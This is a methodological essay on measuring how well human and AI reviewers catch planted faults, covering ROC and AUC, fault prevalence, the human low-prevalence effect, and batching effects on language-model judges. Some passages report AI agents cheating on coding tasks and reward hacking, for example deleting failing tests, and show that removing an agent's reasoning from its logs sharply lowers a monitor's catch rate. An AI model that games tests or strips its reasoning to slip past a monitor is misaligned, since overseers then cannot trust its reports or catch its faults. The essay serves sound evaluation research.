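If a reviewer returns a suspicion score for each item, the tester can try every possible criterion. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at each criterion. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't assume bell-shaped score distributions.

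The AUC averages the catch rate over all false-alarm rates, including rates of 50% or more that few users would tolerate, so it doesn't reflect where on the curve the reviewer will operate. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They prompted AI agents to cheat on programming tasks and collected 3,632 logs of successful cheating and 2,352 logs of honest solutions. GPT-5.4 scored each log for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. It read the cheating logs in three versions: complete, with the reasoning rewritten to remove explicit mentions of cheating, and with all the agent's commentary deleted.

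| Version of the cheating logs | AUC | Catch rate at 5% false alarms | Catch rate predicted from the AUC with equal-width humps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% | 83% |
| Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 62% | 74% |
| Commentary deleted | 0.92 | 44% | 62% |

Even with a high AUC of 0.92, a monitor limited to 5% false alarms would miss 56% of the cheating, up from 18% with complete logs. The last column gives the catch rate calculated from each AUC by way of d′ (d′ = √2 × z(AUC)). This calculation works for complete logs but is badly off for the others, so the tester has to measure the catch rate at the false-alarm rate that users will accept. Bercovich and colleagues compared all three versions with the same scores for honest logs, which kept their commentary, and this mismatch may have affected the size of the drop.

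### Scores that depend on the mix

The share of faulty items, p, affects accuracy and F1 as well as precision, enough to change which reviewer ranks first. For the script that flags everything, precision equals p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.67 when half the items are faulty and 0.95 when 90% are.

| Score | Faulty items | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 72% | 92% | 10% |
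| | 50% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| | 90% | 88% | 72% | 90% |
| Precision | 10% | 25% | 56% | 10% |
| | 50% | 75% | 92% | 50% |
| | 90% | 96% | 99% | 90% |
| F1 | 10% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| | 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| | 90% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 80% | 82% | 50% |

When 90% of the items are faulty, the script scores higher than both reviewers on accuracy and F1. B has a higher F1 than A in the suite with 10% faulty items, but a lower F1 in the other two. The catch rate, false-alarm rate, d′, c, J, balanced accuracy and AUC don't change with the share of faulty items, apart from small effects of the log-linear correction and of chance in small groups.

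Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, build their case for that measure on this stability. They consider a developer who uses an AI judge to compare how often different models misbehave. If the true rate is x, a judge with catch rate C and false-alarm rate F reports

y = Cx + F(1 − x).

When two models' true fault rates differ by Δx, the reviewer reports a difference of (C − F)Δx, so J is the fraction of the true difference that the reviewer reports. If one model makes faulty items 10% of the time and another 20%, reviewer A reports 36% and 42%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. Reviewer B reports 12.4% and 18.8%, a gap of 6.4 points.

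Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which a developer had to choose one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew each judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate independently from 0 to 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among judges that a developer would seriously consider.

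The argument is strong for comparing models, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for each model. It is weaker for a reviewer whose individual flags and misses have consequences. In one of Collot and colleagues' real examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. A more cautious judge caught 47 and raised 69. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first judge (81% to 75%), while accuracy and F1 are higher for the cautious one. Collot and colleagues call the first judge the right choice, but it raises 64 more false alarms while catching only 16 more violations. For a team that has to act on each flag, the first judge is better only if a miss is worse than four false alarms.

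Weighting the two rates equally usually weights the two errors unequally. In that example, one extra miss lowers the catch rate by 1/83 and one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/917, so a miss lowers balanced accuracy about 11 times as much as a false alarm does. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that J always implies a relative weight for the two errors. A miss counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms, where p is the share of items that are faulty, so the two errors count equally only when half the items are faulty. Smits considers it unlikely that a decision-maker's view of the two errors would shift with prevalence in this way. Collot and colleagues accept that some users, such as safety teams, will care more about one error than the other, and recommend reporting both error rates as well.

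A team that can put even a rough price on each error should use those prices directly. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs a, the expected cost per item is

p(1 − C)m + (1 − p)Fa.

With equal numbers of faulty and clean items, reviewer A is cheaper than reviewer B if a miss costs more than 1.2 false alarms. If 5% of items are faulty, a miss has to cost more than about 23. B's higher d′ doesn't settle the matter unless the team can also move B's criterion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. (The best criterion also depends on how rare faults are.)

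### Abstentions and suspicion scores

The rule for abstentions can matter more than the choice of measure. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 faulty and 50 clean items. It flags 30 faulty items and abstains on 15, and it flags 5 clean items and abstains on 10.

| Treatment of abstentions | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 86% | 13% | 2.22 |
| Count them as flags | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
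| Count them as clearances | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Count them as errors | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

Leaving abstentions out of the scoring rewards a reviewer for skipping the hard items. Scoring them by what would happen in real use is safer. If an abstention sends the item to a human checker, it should count as a flag, but without credit for naming the fault. If the abstention lets the item through, it should count as a clearance.

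A reply that a program can't read may not show whether the reviewer doubted the answer. Shah and colleagues counted an unreadable reply as a miss on a faulty answer and a false alarm on a correct one, which suits a system that has to return a usable verdict. Chen and colleagues dropped unreadable replies, but only nine of 4,560 were unreadable, so the choice hardly mattered.

If abstentions do express doubt, the tester can treat "clear", "abstain" and "flag" as a three-point scale of suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that a scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points on the ROC curve, so this one gives two. The reviewer in the example has 60% catches and 10% false alarms if only flags count, and 90% and 30% if abstentions count as well. The tester doesn't have to choose between these points until someone decides what an abstention should trigger.

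The same approach works for finer scores. Many reviewers return a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. The tester should convert the pair into one suspicion score, because 90% confidence that an item is clean means very little suspicion. For example, a flag can score 50 plus half the confidence, and a clearance 50 minus half the confidence. The tester should keep the full scores and choose any cut-off on separate labelled items, as Collot and colleagues advise, since a cut-off chosen on the test items will look better than it is. Bercovich and colleagues could set a 5% false-alarm rate with some precision because they had 2,352 honest logs. In a suite with 40 clean controls, a threshold set at that rate depends on two items.

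Some confidence scores differ too little between right and wrong verdicts for a cut-off to help. In Chen and colleagues' test, Qwen3-next-80b's average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation, almost the same as when it correctly accepted one (94.9). Gemma-3-27b's scores were more promising, averaging 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances. A tester who wants to filter out false alarms should also compare the confidence of wrong rejections with that of right ones, because a higher cut-off removes both.

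Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, may not be a reliable way to move the criterion of a reviewer without useful scores, because it can also change the AUC. Cacioli found that raising the temperature increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, even as the models answered fewer questions correctly. Results at different temperatures therefore don't necessarily lie on one ROC curve.

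## How rarity changes what human reviewers catch

The share of faulty items isn't used to calculate the catch rate, but it changes how people behave. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This complicates any planted-fault test of human reviewers, because a test suite usually has a much larger share of faulty items than real work does.

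Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Volunteers looked for a target in cluttered displays, somewhat like X-ray images of baggage, and the experimenters varied how many displays contained one. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

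Frequent targets don't necessarily help people find rare targets of a different kind. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of displays and a gun in only 1%. The frequent bottles did not reduce the miss rate for guns. A suite in which half the items are faulty could therefore still produce a low-prevalence effect for a fault type that appears only once or twice. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a more extreme case in millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

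Professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a 2013 study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe ran what amounts to a planted-fault test in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is very rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session. The miss rate for cancers was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a special session differs from a working day in more than how common cancer is.

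### A stricter criterion

In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 adults searched for a tool among everyday objects such as toys and clothes. Ten of them could not correct their answers. The table shows those ten adults' average error rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Displays with a tool | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
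| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

As tools became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Their criterion for reporting a tool became stricter, while their discriminability (d′) stayed the same. The d′ values are less precise than their close match suggests, because the three false-alarm rates are based on only about 7, 4 and 6 false alarms.

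*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) supports this with much more data, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. The criterion was stricter in the low-prevalence condition by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. The average difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. The criterion shift was about as large in professionals as in novices, and it grew with the gap in prevalence.

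The true average shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked the necessary data. An average change in d′ near zero doesn't rule out a loss of skill in particular tasks. Chen and Howe cite studies of mammograms, cervical smears and baggage in which d′ seemed to depend on prevalence.

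### Why flagging less can be rational

Suppose that an item's features are L times as common among faulty items as among clean ones. If a share p of all items are faulty, the odds that this item is faulty are L × p/(1 − p). A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should flag the item when L is greater than

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for clean items and one for faulty ones, this cut-off puts the criterion at c = ln β / d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best cut-off gives these results:

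| Faulty items | Catch rate, equal costs | False-alarm rate, equal costs | Catch rate, miss 10 times as costly | False-alarm rate, miss 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 98% | 56% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 85% | 17% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 58% | 3.6% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best cut-off catches 84% of faults when half the items are faulty but 17% when 2% are, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling faulty items from clean ones. Among 1,000 items with 20 faults, the stricter cut-off produces about 17 misses and 2 false alarms. The cut-off suited to a half-faulty suite would produce 3 misses but about 155 false alarms.

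Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers set their criterion 0.78 higher at 2% prevalence than at 50%. The optimal rise under the formula is somewhat larger, about 1.04 with a d′ of 3.7, because β grows 49-fold between those prevalences however the two errors are weighted.

Whether such a shift is desirable depends on how bad each kind of error is, and in screening or auditing a miss is often much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best cut-off at 2% prevalence is the same as for a half-faulty suite where both errors are equally bad. People don't seem to make this adjustment just because someone asks them to. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that it was imperative not to miss a "dangerous" item and warned them against answering "absent" automatically, yet the ten who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Scientific American's *Why We Don't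 See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* likewise argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

### Quitting early, answering hastily and drifting off

A "stricter criterion" describes a pattern of more missed targets and fewer false alarms, but it doesn't explain the cause. A person who examines less of each item, or who answers "absent" out of habit, will produce the same pattern.

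Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that rarity changes both how much evidence a person needs before accepting an object as a target and how long the person searches before giving up. In their data, people gave "absent" answers sooner when targets were rarer, but the time they took to report a target didn't change. Eye tracking supports both parts of this account. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, write that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and are more likely to look straight at a target and dismiss it.

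An auditor could fail either by never opening the script that produced a coefficient or by opening it and letting the discrepancy pass. A tester can partly separate the two failures by logging which files each auditor opens. Making people search longer may not be enough to prevent misses. Chen and Howe report that enforced delays did not reduce them in difficult searches.

Fleck and Mitroff attributed the misses to haste. The other ten volunteers in their experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 27% of tools at 2% prevalence, much like the group without the key. After corrections, it missed 10%, the same rate as at 10% prevalence, and 94% of the corrections fixed misses. They had evidently noticed many of the tools just after pressing "absent".

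This explanation seems to hold mainly for quick, easy searches. Chen and Howe note that in harder searches, the effect remained even when people could correct or confirm their answers. Fleck and Mitroff noted that their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They therefore doubted that radiologists had the same problem, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The later hospital study makes that conclusion look premature and suggests that slips of the finger are only part of the explanation. Such slips are even less likely to explain the misses of an auditor who spends an afternoon on each analysis.

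*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people miss rare targets because their thoughts drift. In an online experiment, 60 people searched displays for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the 1,420 displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the difference was larger when targets were rare. Statistical models fitted the accuracy data far worse when they left out mind wandering, and adding prevalence to a model that already included it improved the fit little or not at all.

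Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect, and even this may be too strong. For displays with a target, the best-fitting model had no link from prevalence to misses or to mind wandering. Taken literally, that leaves no low-prevalence effect to explain, although the same experiment had found one. The models gave each person a separate baseline, and each person saw only one level of prevalence, so the baselines may have absorbed much of the difference between the groups. The experimenters also measured mind wandering without manipulating it. The link between mind wandering and missed targets is convincing, but it is still uncertain how much of the low-prevalence effect mind wandering causes.

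### Feedback, and the opposite effect

In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, telling people after every trial whether they were right added almost one standard deviation to the criterion shift, compared with no feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing next time. Feedback summaries at the end of each block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

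Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge whether dots were blue, whether faces were threatening and whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. As clear examples became rarer, people loosened their criterion and flagged a larger share of borderline cases, for instance by calling purple dots blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

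Results for medical images fall somewhere between these. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), Wolfe found that when skin lesions were rare, people judging them became stricter with feedback and slightly looser without it. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe's *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), both novices and experts became stricter with feedback, but neither shifted significantly without it.

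The low-prevalence effect doesn't require feedback, though. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but they announced before each set of displays how common the tools would be. People probably become stricter whenever they learn that targets are rare, whether through feedback or by being told.

The effect of rarity may also depend on the kind of target. A T is clearly different from an L, whereas blue shades gradually into purple. Among planted faults, a coefficient that doesn't match the script's output is more like the T, and an overstated conclusion is more like the dots. In a long run of sound papers, a reviewer might overlook a fabricated number and also start objecting to milder and milder overstatement.

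Real auditors seldom get feedback on each decision. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study in which security professionals missed rare fake IDs, points out that a screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer. Testers can give feedback on planted items because they already know the answers to those.

### Remedies

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including showing searchers which parts of a display they haven't looked at and presenting each display in two halves. Filming people made them more accurate in general but didn't shrink the gap between common and rare targets. Having two people search the same images has had mixed results, partly because the second person tends to miss the same targets as the first.

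**Bursts of common targets** have worked better. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues ran a simulated baggage search with 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence and no feedback. Among these they inserted ten blocks of 40 trials with 50% prevalence and feedback. Chen and Howe report that the miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the common ones. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly loosened the criterion for reporting a target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only manipulation in that set of experiments that helped. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts also raised d′. But the benefit fades within a few dozen trials, and the bursts in the 2007 design added 40% to the workload.

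**Probe trials** are extra trials with targets, scattered through the ordinary work. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Fifty extra trials with feedback raised the catch rate on the ordinary displays, with no significant difference between a single burst, in which half the trials had targets, and scattered probes, which all had targets.

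In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the probes, which may explain the selective improvement. Their overall catch rate rose from 68% to 76%. In a fourth experiment, the benefit for the more frequent letter remained without feedback, so the extra targets seem to have helped largely by making that letter seem more common.

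Becker and colleagues think the probes improved discrimination, since false alarms didn't increase. But false alarms were so rare, around 1% or 2%, that the team couldn't calculate d′ properly. A change in readiness to flag could easily have gone unnoticed.

**Catch trials** had a clearer drawback in simulated breast screening. Chen and Howe compared two protocols that required the same amount of work. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images, which always contained a target and were followed by feedback. This raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. With artificial tumours on a noisy background, the extra images probably raised the catch rate, but they also nearly tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%, and did not improve d′. The study was small, with 14 initial readers,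 mostly students. Chen and Howe still advised against a clinical trial, which seems reasonable given how many healthy women would be recalled at that rate.

In **similarity search**, people pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target is there. Taylor and colleagues tested this in three experiments, reported in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, and could no longer detect a low-prevalence effect. An auditor could do the same by naming the most suspicious claim in every report. But this also flags a claim in every sound report, and someone still has to decide which flagged claims contain real faults. Becker and colleagues describe a follow-up that added this second decision, and the low-prevalence effect came back.

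Incentives and misleading feedback can also change the criterion. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although prevalence still had a stronger influence than reward. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers exaggerated to mammogram readers how many cancers they had missed. The readers then reported cancer too readily. An employer who misled auditors in this way would probably lose their trust once they found out.

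### When most reviewers miss the same fault

Organisations often take a majority vote of several judgements to make them more reliable, but this can increase misses when the target is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows this by reanalysing an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or harmless cells, knowing in advance what share were blasts. When 10% were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more.

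If each of three reviewers independently catches a fault with probability q, a majority of them catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). Majority voting therefore raises a 70% catch rate to 78% but lowers a 40% catch rate to 35%. It improves the catch rate only when q is above 50%, and a strict criterion for flagging faults can push reviewers below that level even when they are good at telling faulty items from clean ones.

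Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these and won prizes based on how they labelled them. They received no feedback on the rest, of which 20% were blasts in both conditions. The experimenters varied only the share of blasts among the known-answer images, setting it at either 20% or 50%.

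When 20% of the known-answer images, which came with feedback, were blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. When half of the known-answer images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became much closer. The share of blasts across all the images rose only from 20% to 30%, so people probably relied heavily on the known-answer images to judge how common blasts were.

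Some groups gave a probability for each image instead of a yes or no. In the condition with 20% blasts throughout, pooling nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of the blasts, while averaging nine probabilities missed fewer. Epping and colleagues also used the known-answer images to correct the estimates statistically. Correcting each person's estimates separately made the results worse, with individuals missing 58% of the blasts. But a further correction to the group averages cut the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The probability estimates evidently contained information about the blasts that was lost in the yes-or-no answers.

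### Human baselines and working auditors

If people are tested on a suite where half the items are faulty, their catch rate is likely to overstate how many faults they would catch when faults are rare. In the earlier example, an auditor with a d′ of 2 catches 84% of faults at 50% prevalence and 17% at 2%. An AI reviewer that caught 70% at both would look worse than the auditor in the suite and much better on the job, even though neither one's skill had changed. For a fair comparison, a tester should give people and the AI reviewer the same items in the same proportions. The tester should also report what the people knew about the share of faults and whether they received feedback, since either can shift their criterion. A human d′ should carry over to other proportions better than a catch rate does, but the tester should check this because rarity has lowered d′ in some studies.

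Planted items in an auditor's everyday work can measure how much the auditor catches or keep the auditor alert, but these purposes conflict. Items meant to keep people alert should be fairly common and come with feedback, which will change the behaviour that the tester wants to measure. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a monitoring set, in which faults are as rare as in production, and a separate feedback set, whose share of faults is chosen to counteract the bias. Becker's results suggest that the feedback set should also cover many types of fault, because practice at spotting one type may not help auditors spot the others.

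Most of this evidence comes from people who looked at images for a few seconds or minutes. Reviewing a paper or a code module takes far longer, requires more reasoning and leaves more room for disagreement about what counts as a fault. Reviewers doing that work could plausibly also give up early or demand more evidence when faults are rare, but the size of the effect could be quite different, and for vaguely defined faults even its direction is uncertain. To learn how human auditors respond to rarity, a tester should give similar auditors the same faults at two prevalences and record false alarms as well as catches.

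## Whether rarity changes what AI reviewers catch

People can respond to the rarity of faults because they remember earlier items or because someone has told them what to expect. An AI model that reviews one item per call may have neither kind of information. Suppose a tester sends each item in a fresh call, with the same instructions and no mention of the fault rate. If the tester then adds 900 clean controls to a suite with 100 faulty items, the model still receives the same inputs for the faulty items, so its expected catch rate cannot change. Its answers may vary from run to run, regardless of the number of clean controls, because most models choose their words partly at random.

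The argument assumes that the faulty items stay the same. A tester who lowers the prevalence by removing some of them may be left with easier or harder ones. How readily the model flags items also depends on its training and on the wording of the prompt ("find the error in this paper" implies that there is one). That readiness is the same whether 2% or 50% of the items are faulty, and it may not be appropriate for either prevalence.

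Prevalence can reach an AI reviewer by four routes:

- The prompt states how common faults are, or how many to expect.
- One prompt contains several items, which the model can compare.
- The reviewer remembers earlier items, as an agent does when it works through a suite in one session.
- The tester picks the reviewer's threshold or prompt by its results on the suite.

### Stating the fault rate

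Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tested a stated rate and batching in the same experiment. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini read titles and abstracts to pick out the studies that belong in a literature review, so the relevant studies correspond to faulty items. The experiment used five software engineering reviews with a total of 6,642 candidate studies, and the share of relevant studies ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. Both models judged every study singly and in batches of 20, each with and without a sentence giving the true share of relevant studies.

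The sentence made little difference. When the models judged studies one at a time, it changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, in no consistent direction. In batches, it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions and 0.9% to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be random. Hida and colleagues report running both models at temperature 0, the least random setting, but *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini doesn't offer that setting.

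An ideal reviewer that had assumed half the studies were relevant would have demanded about 33 times stronger evidence on learning that only 2.9% are, according to the cut-off formula for rare faults. Llama may have ignored the one sentence stating this in a prompt that also held 20 abstracts, and a more prominent or differently worded statement might have worked better.

Some indirect evidence suggests that instructions do little to change AI judges' verdicts. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of an unsafe request. On one multilingual set of requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. They changed over twice as many when the same task was presented as sorting requests into "class 1" and "class 2", with no mention of safety.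 These results concern definitions rather than fault rates, but a judge that keeps to the boundary it learned in training might well disregard both.

Telling a model how many errors to expect in an item can have a much larger effect. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt wrongly implied six, it reported six, making up the number with things like the spacing around full stops. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11 reported errors to two when the prompt suggested two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two when the prompt suggested five. These are single passages picked as illustrations, so they show that the effect can happen but not how often. Hida and colleagues may have seen so little effect because a rate, unlike a count, leaves open whether a particular item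 has any faults.

### Several items in one prompt

Batching affected decisions much more than the stated rate did. It changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama's decisions and between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. The table shows the net change, in percentage points, in the share of studies each model included.

| Relevant studies | Studies in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
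| 2.9% | 1,812 | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | 2,048 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | 1,527 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | 955 | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | 300 | −25.3 | −11.0 |

With batching, Llama flagged more studies where relevant ones were rare and far fewer where they were common. People tend to do the opposite. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward including a moderate share of every batch. A batch of 20 contains fewer than one relevant study on average when 2.9% of studies are relevant, and about 11 when 53% are, so this tendency would add flags in the first case and remove them in the second.

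Only one review was balanced, and the reviews also differed in topic, criteria and presumably how clear the abstracts were. Any of these differences could explain the drop. GPT-5-mini's drop adds less support than it seems to, because it comes from the same 300 studies. Among the other four reviews, the shift doesn't consistently follow prevalence, and GPT-5-mini hardly shifted in three of them. Each condition also ran only once, with one grouping of studies into batches. The experiment is good evidence that batching can change how readily a model flags studies, but weak evidence that prevalence determines the direction of the change.

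In the review where 3.5% of studies were relevant, for example, batching changed 101 of Llama's decisions from "exclude" to "include", 29 of them correctly, and changed 13 decisions on relevant studies from "include" to "exclude". As a result, Llama's catch rate rose by about 23 points and its false-alarm rate by about 4. Its F2 score, which is like F1 but gives more weight to catches, improved from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 got better.

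Most research on batching has tested whether it saves money without hurting accuracy. Pipal and colleagues had eight models classify 3,962 tweets, with between one and 1,000 tweets per prompt. Up to 100 per prompt, six of the eight stayed within 2 points of their single-tweet accuracy, at less than a fifth of the token cost. But accuracy can stay level while catches fall and correct clearances rise, so this doesn't rule out a change in criterion. On one task, sorting tweets by topic, several models did better in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues think the neighbouring tweets may have shown the models how common each topic was, which would mean the mix influenced their verdicts.

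Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, varied only the batch size, keeping the overall mix fixed at 93 relevant abstracts among 790. They reported catches and correct clearances separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 85% of the relevant abstracts when it screened them one at a time and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5 mini caught 88% in batches of 200 but 48% in batches of 400. Its rate of correct clearances (specificity) also fell, to 92%, so it apparently became worse at the task, not just stricter. Batch size can therefore change the catch rate substantially even when prevalence is fixed, so comparisons between prevalences have to use the same batch size.

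A cleaner way to study the influence of neighbouring items is to keep the scored items the same and change only those around them. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with search results. Each batch ended with the same four or eight fairly relevant documents, which followed either highly relevant documents or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored the final documents lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so only in the smallest batches, and in the largest the difference was slightly reversed. In a planted-fault suite, the equivalent would be a reviewer passing a mild overstatement because it follows several fabricated results. However, these models are old, and a relevance score can shift more easily than a verdict on whether a number matches its source.

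### TRACE

In one test, AI models scored better at detecting faults in AI agents' records when faults were rarer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic records of coding sessions. In 268 of them, the agent commits a reward hack, meaning it games the measure of success, for instance by deleting a failing test. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, read the records in clusters of one, five or ten, of which 25%, 50% or 90% were benign.

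Reading records together seems to have helped. GPT-5.2's detection score rose from 45% on single records to 63% on clusters. The scores for naming the type of hack, which Deshpande and colleagues call match rates, also rose for every model as the benign share went from 25% to 90%. If these scores were catch rates, the models would be catching a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is the reverse of what people do.

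They aren't catch rates, however. The detection score is a macro F1, which averages the F1 for hacks and the F1 for benign records, and F1 moves with prevalence even when the reviewer doesn't change. Take a reviewer that always catches 45% of hacks and never raises a false alarm. (Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this on single records, where it flagged few but was right every time.)

| Benign records | F1 for hacks | F1 for benign records | Macro F1 |
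|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The score rises by more than 20 points with no change in what the reviewer catches. A reviewer with more false alarms would gain less, and might even lose points between 50% and 90%.

The match rate is harder to interpret. It is also a macro F1, but it measures how well the model names the type of hack in the records it has correctly flagged. A model that flags only the most blatant hacks could get a higher match rate while catching fewer hacks overall. The mix of hack types in a cluster could also affect the average.

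Some of the rise may come from the prompt, which asks the models to compare the records and identify "outliers" that show reward hacking. When three quarters of a cluster are hacks, they are not outliers. A model that interpreted "outliers" literally and flagged about two records in every cluster of ten could catch the lone hack in a 90% benign cluster, but at most two of the seven or eight in a 25% benign one. Flagging about the same number of records in every cluster would also produce the pattern Hida and colleagues found in Llama.

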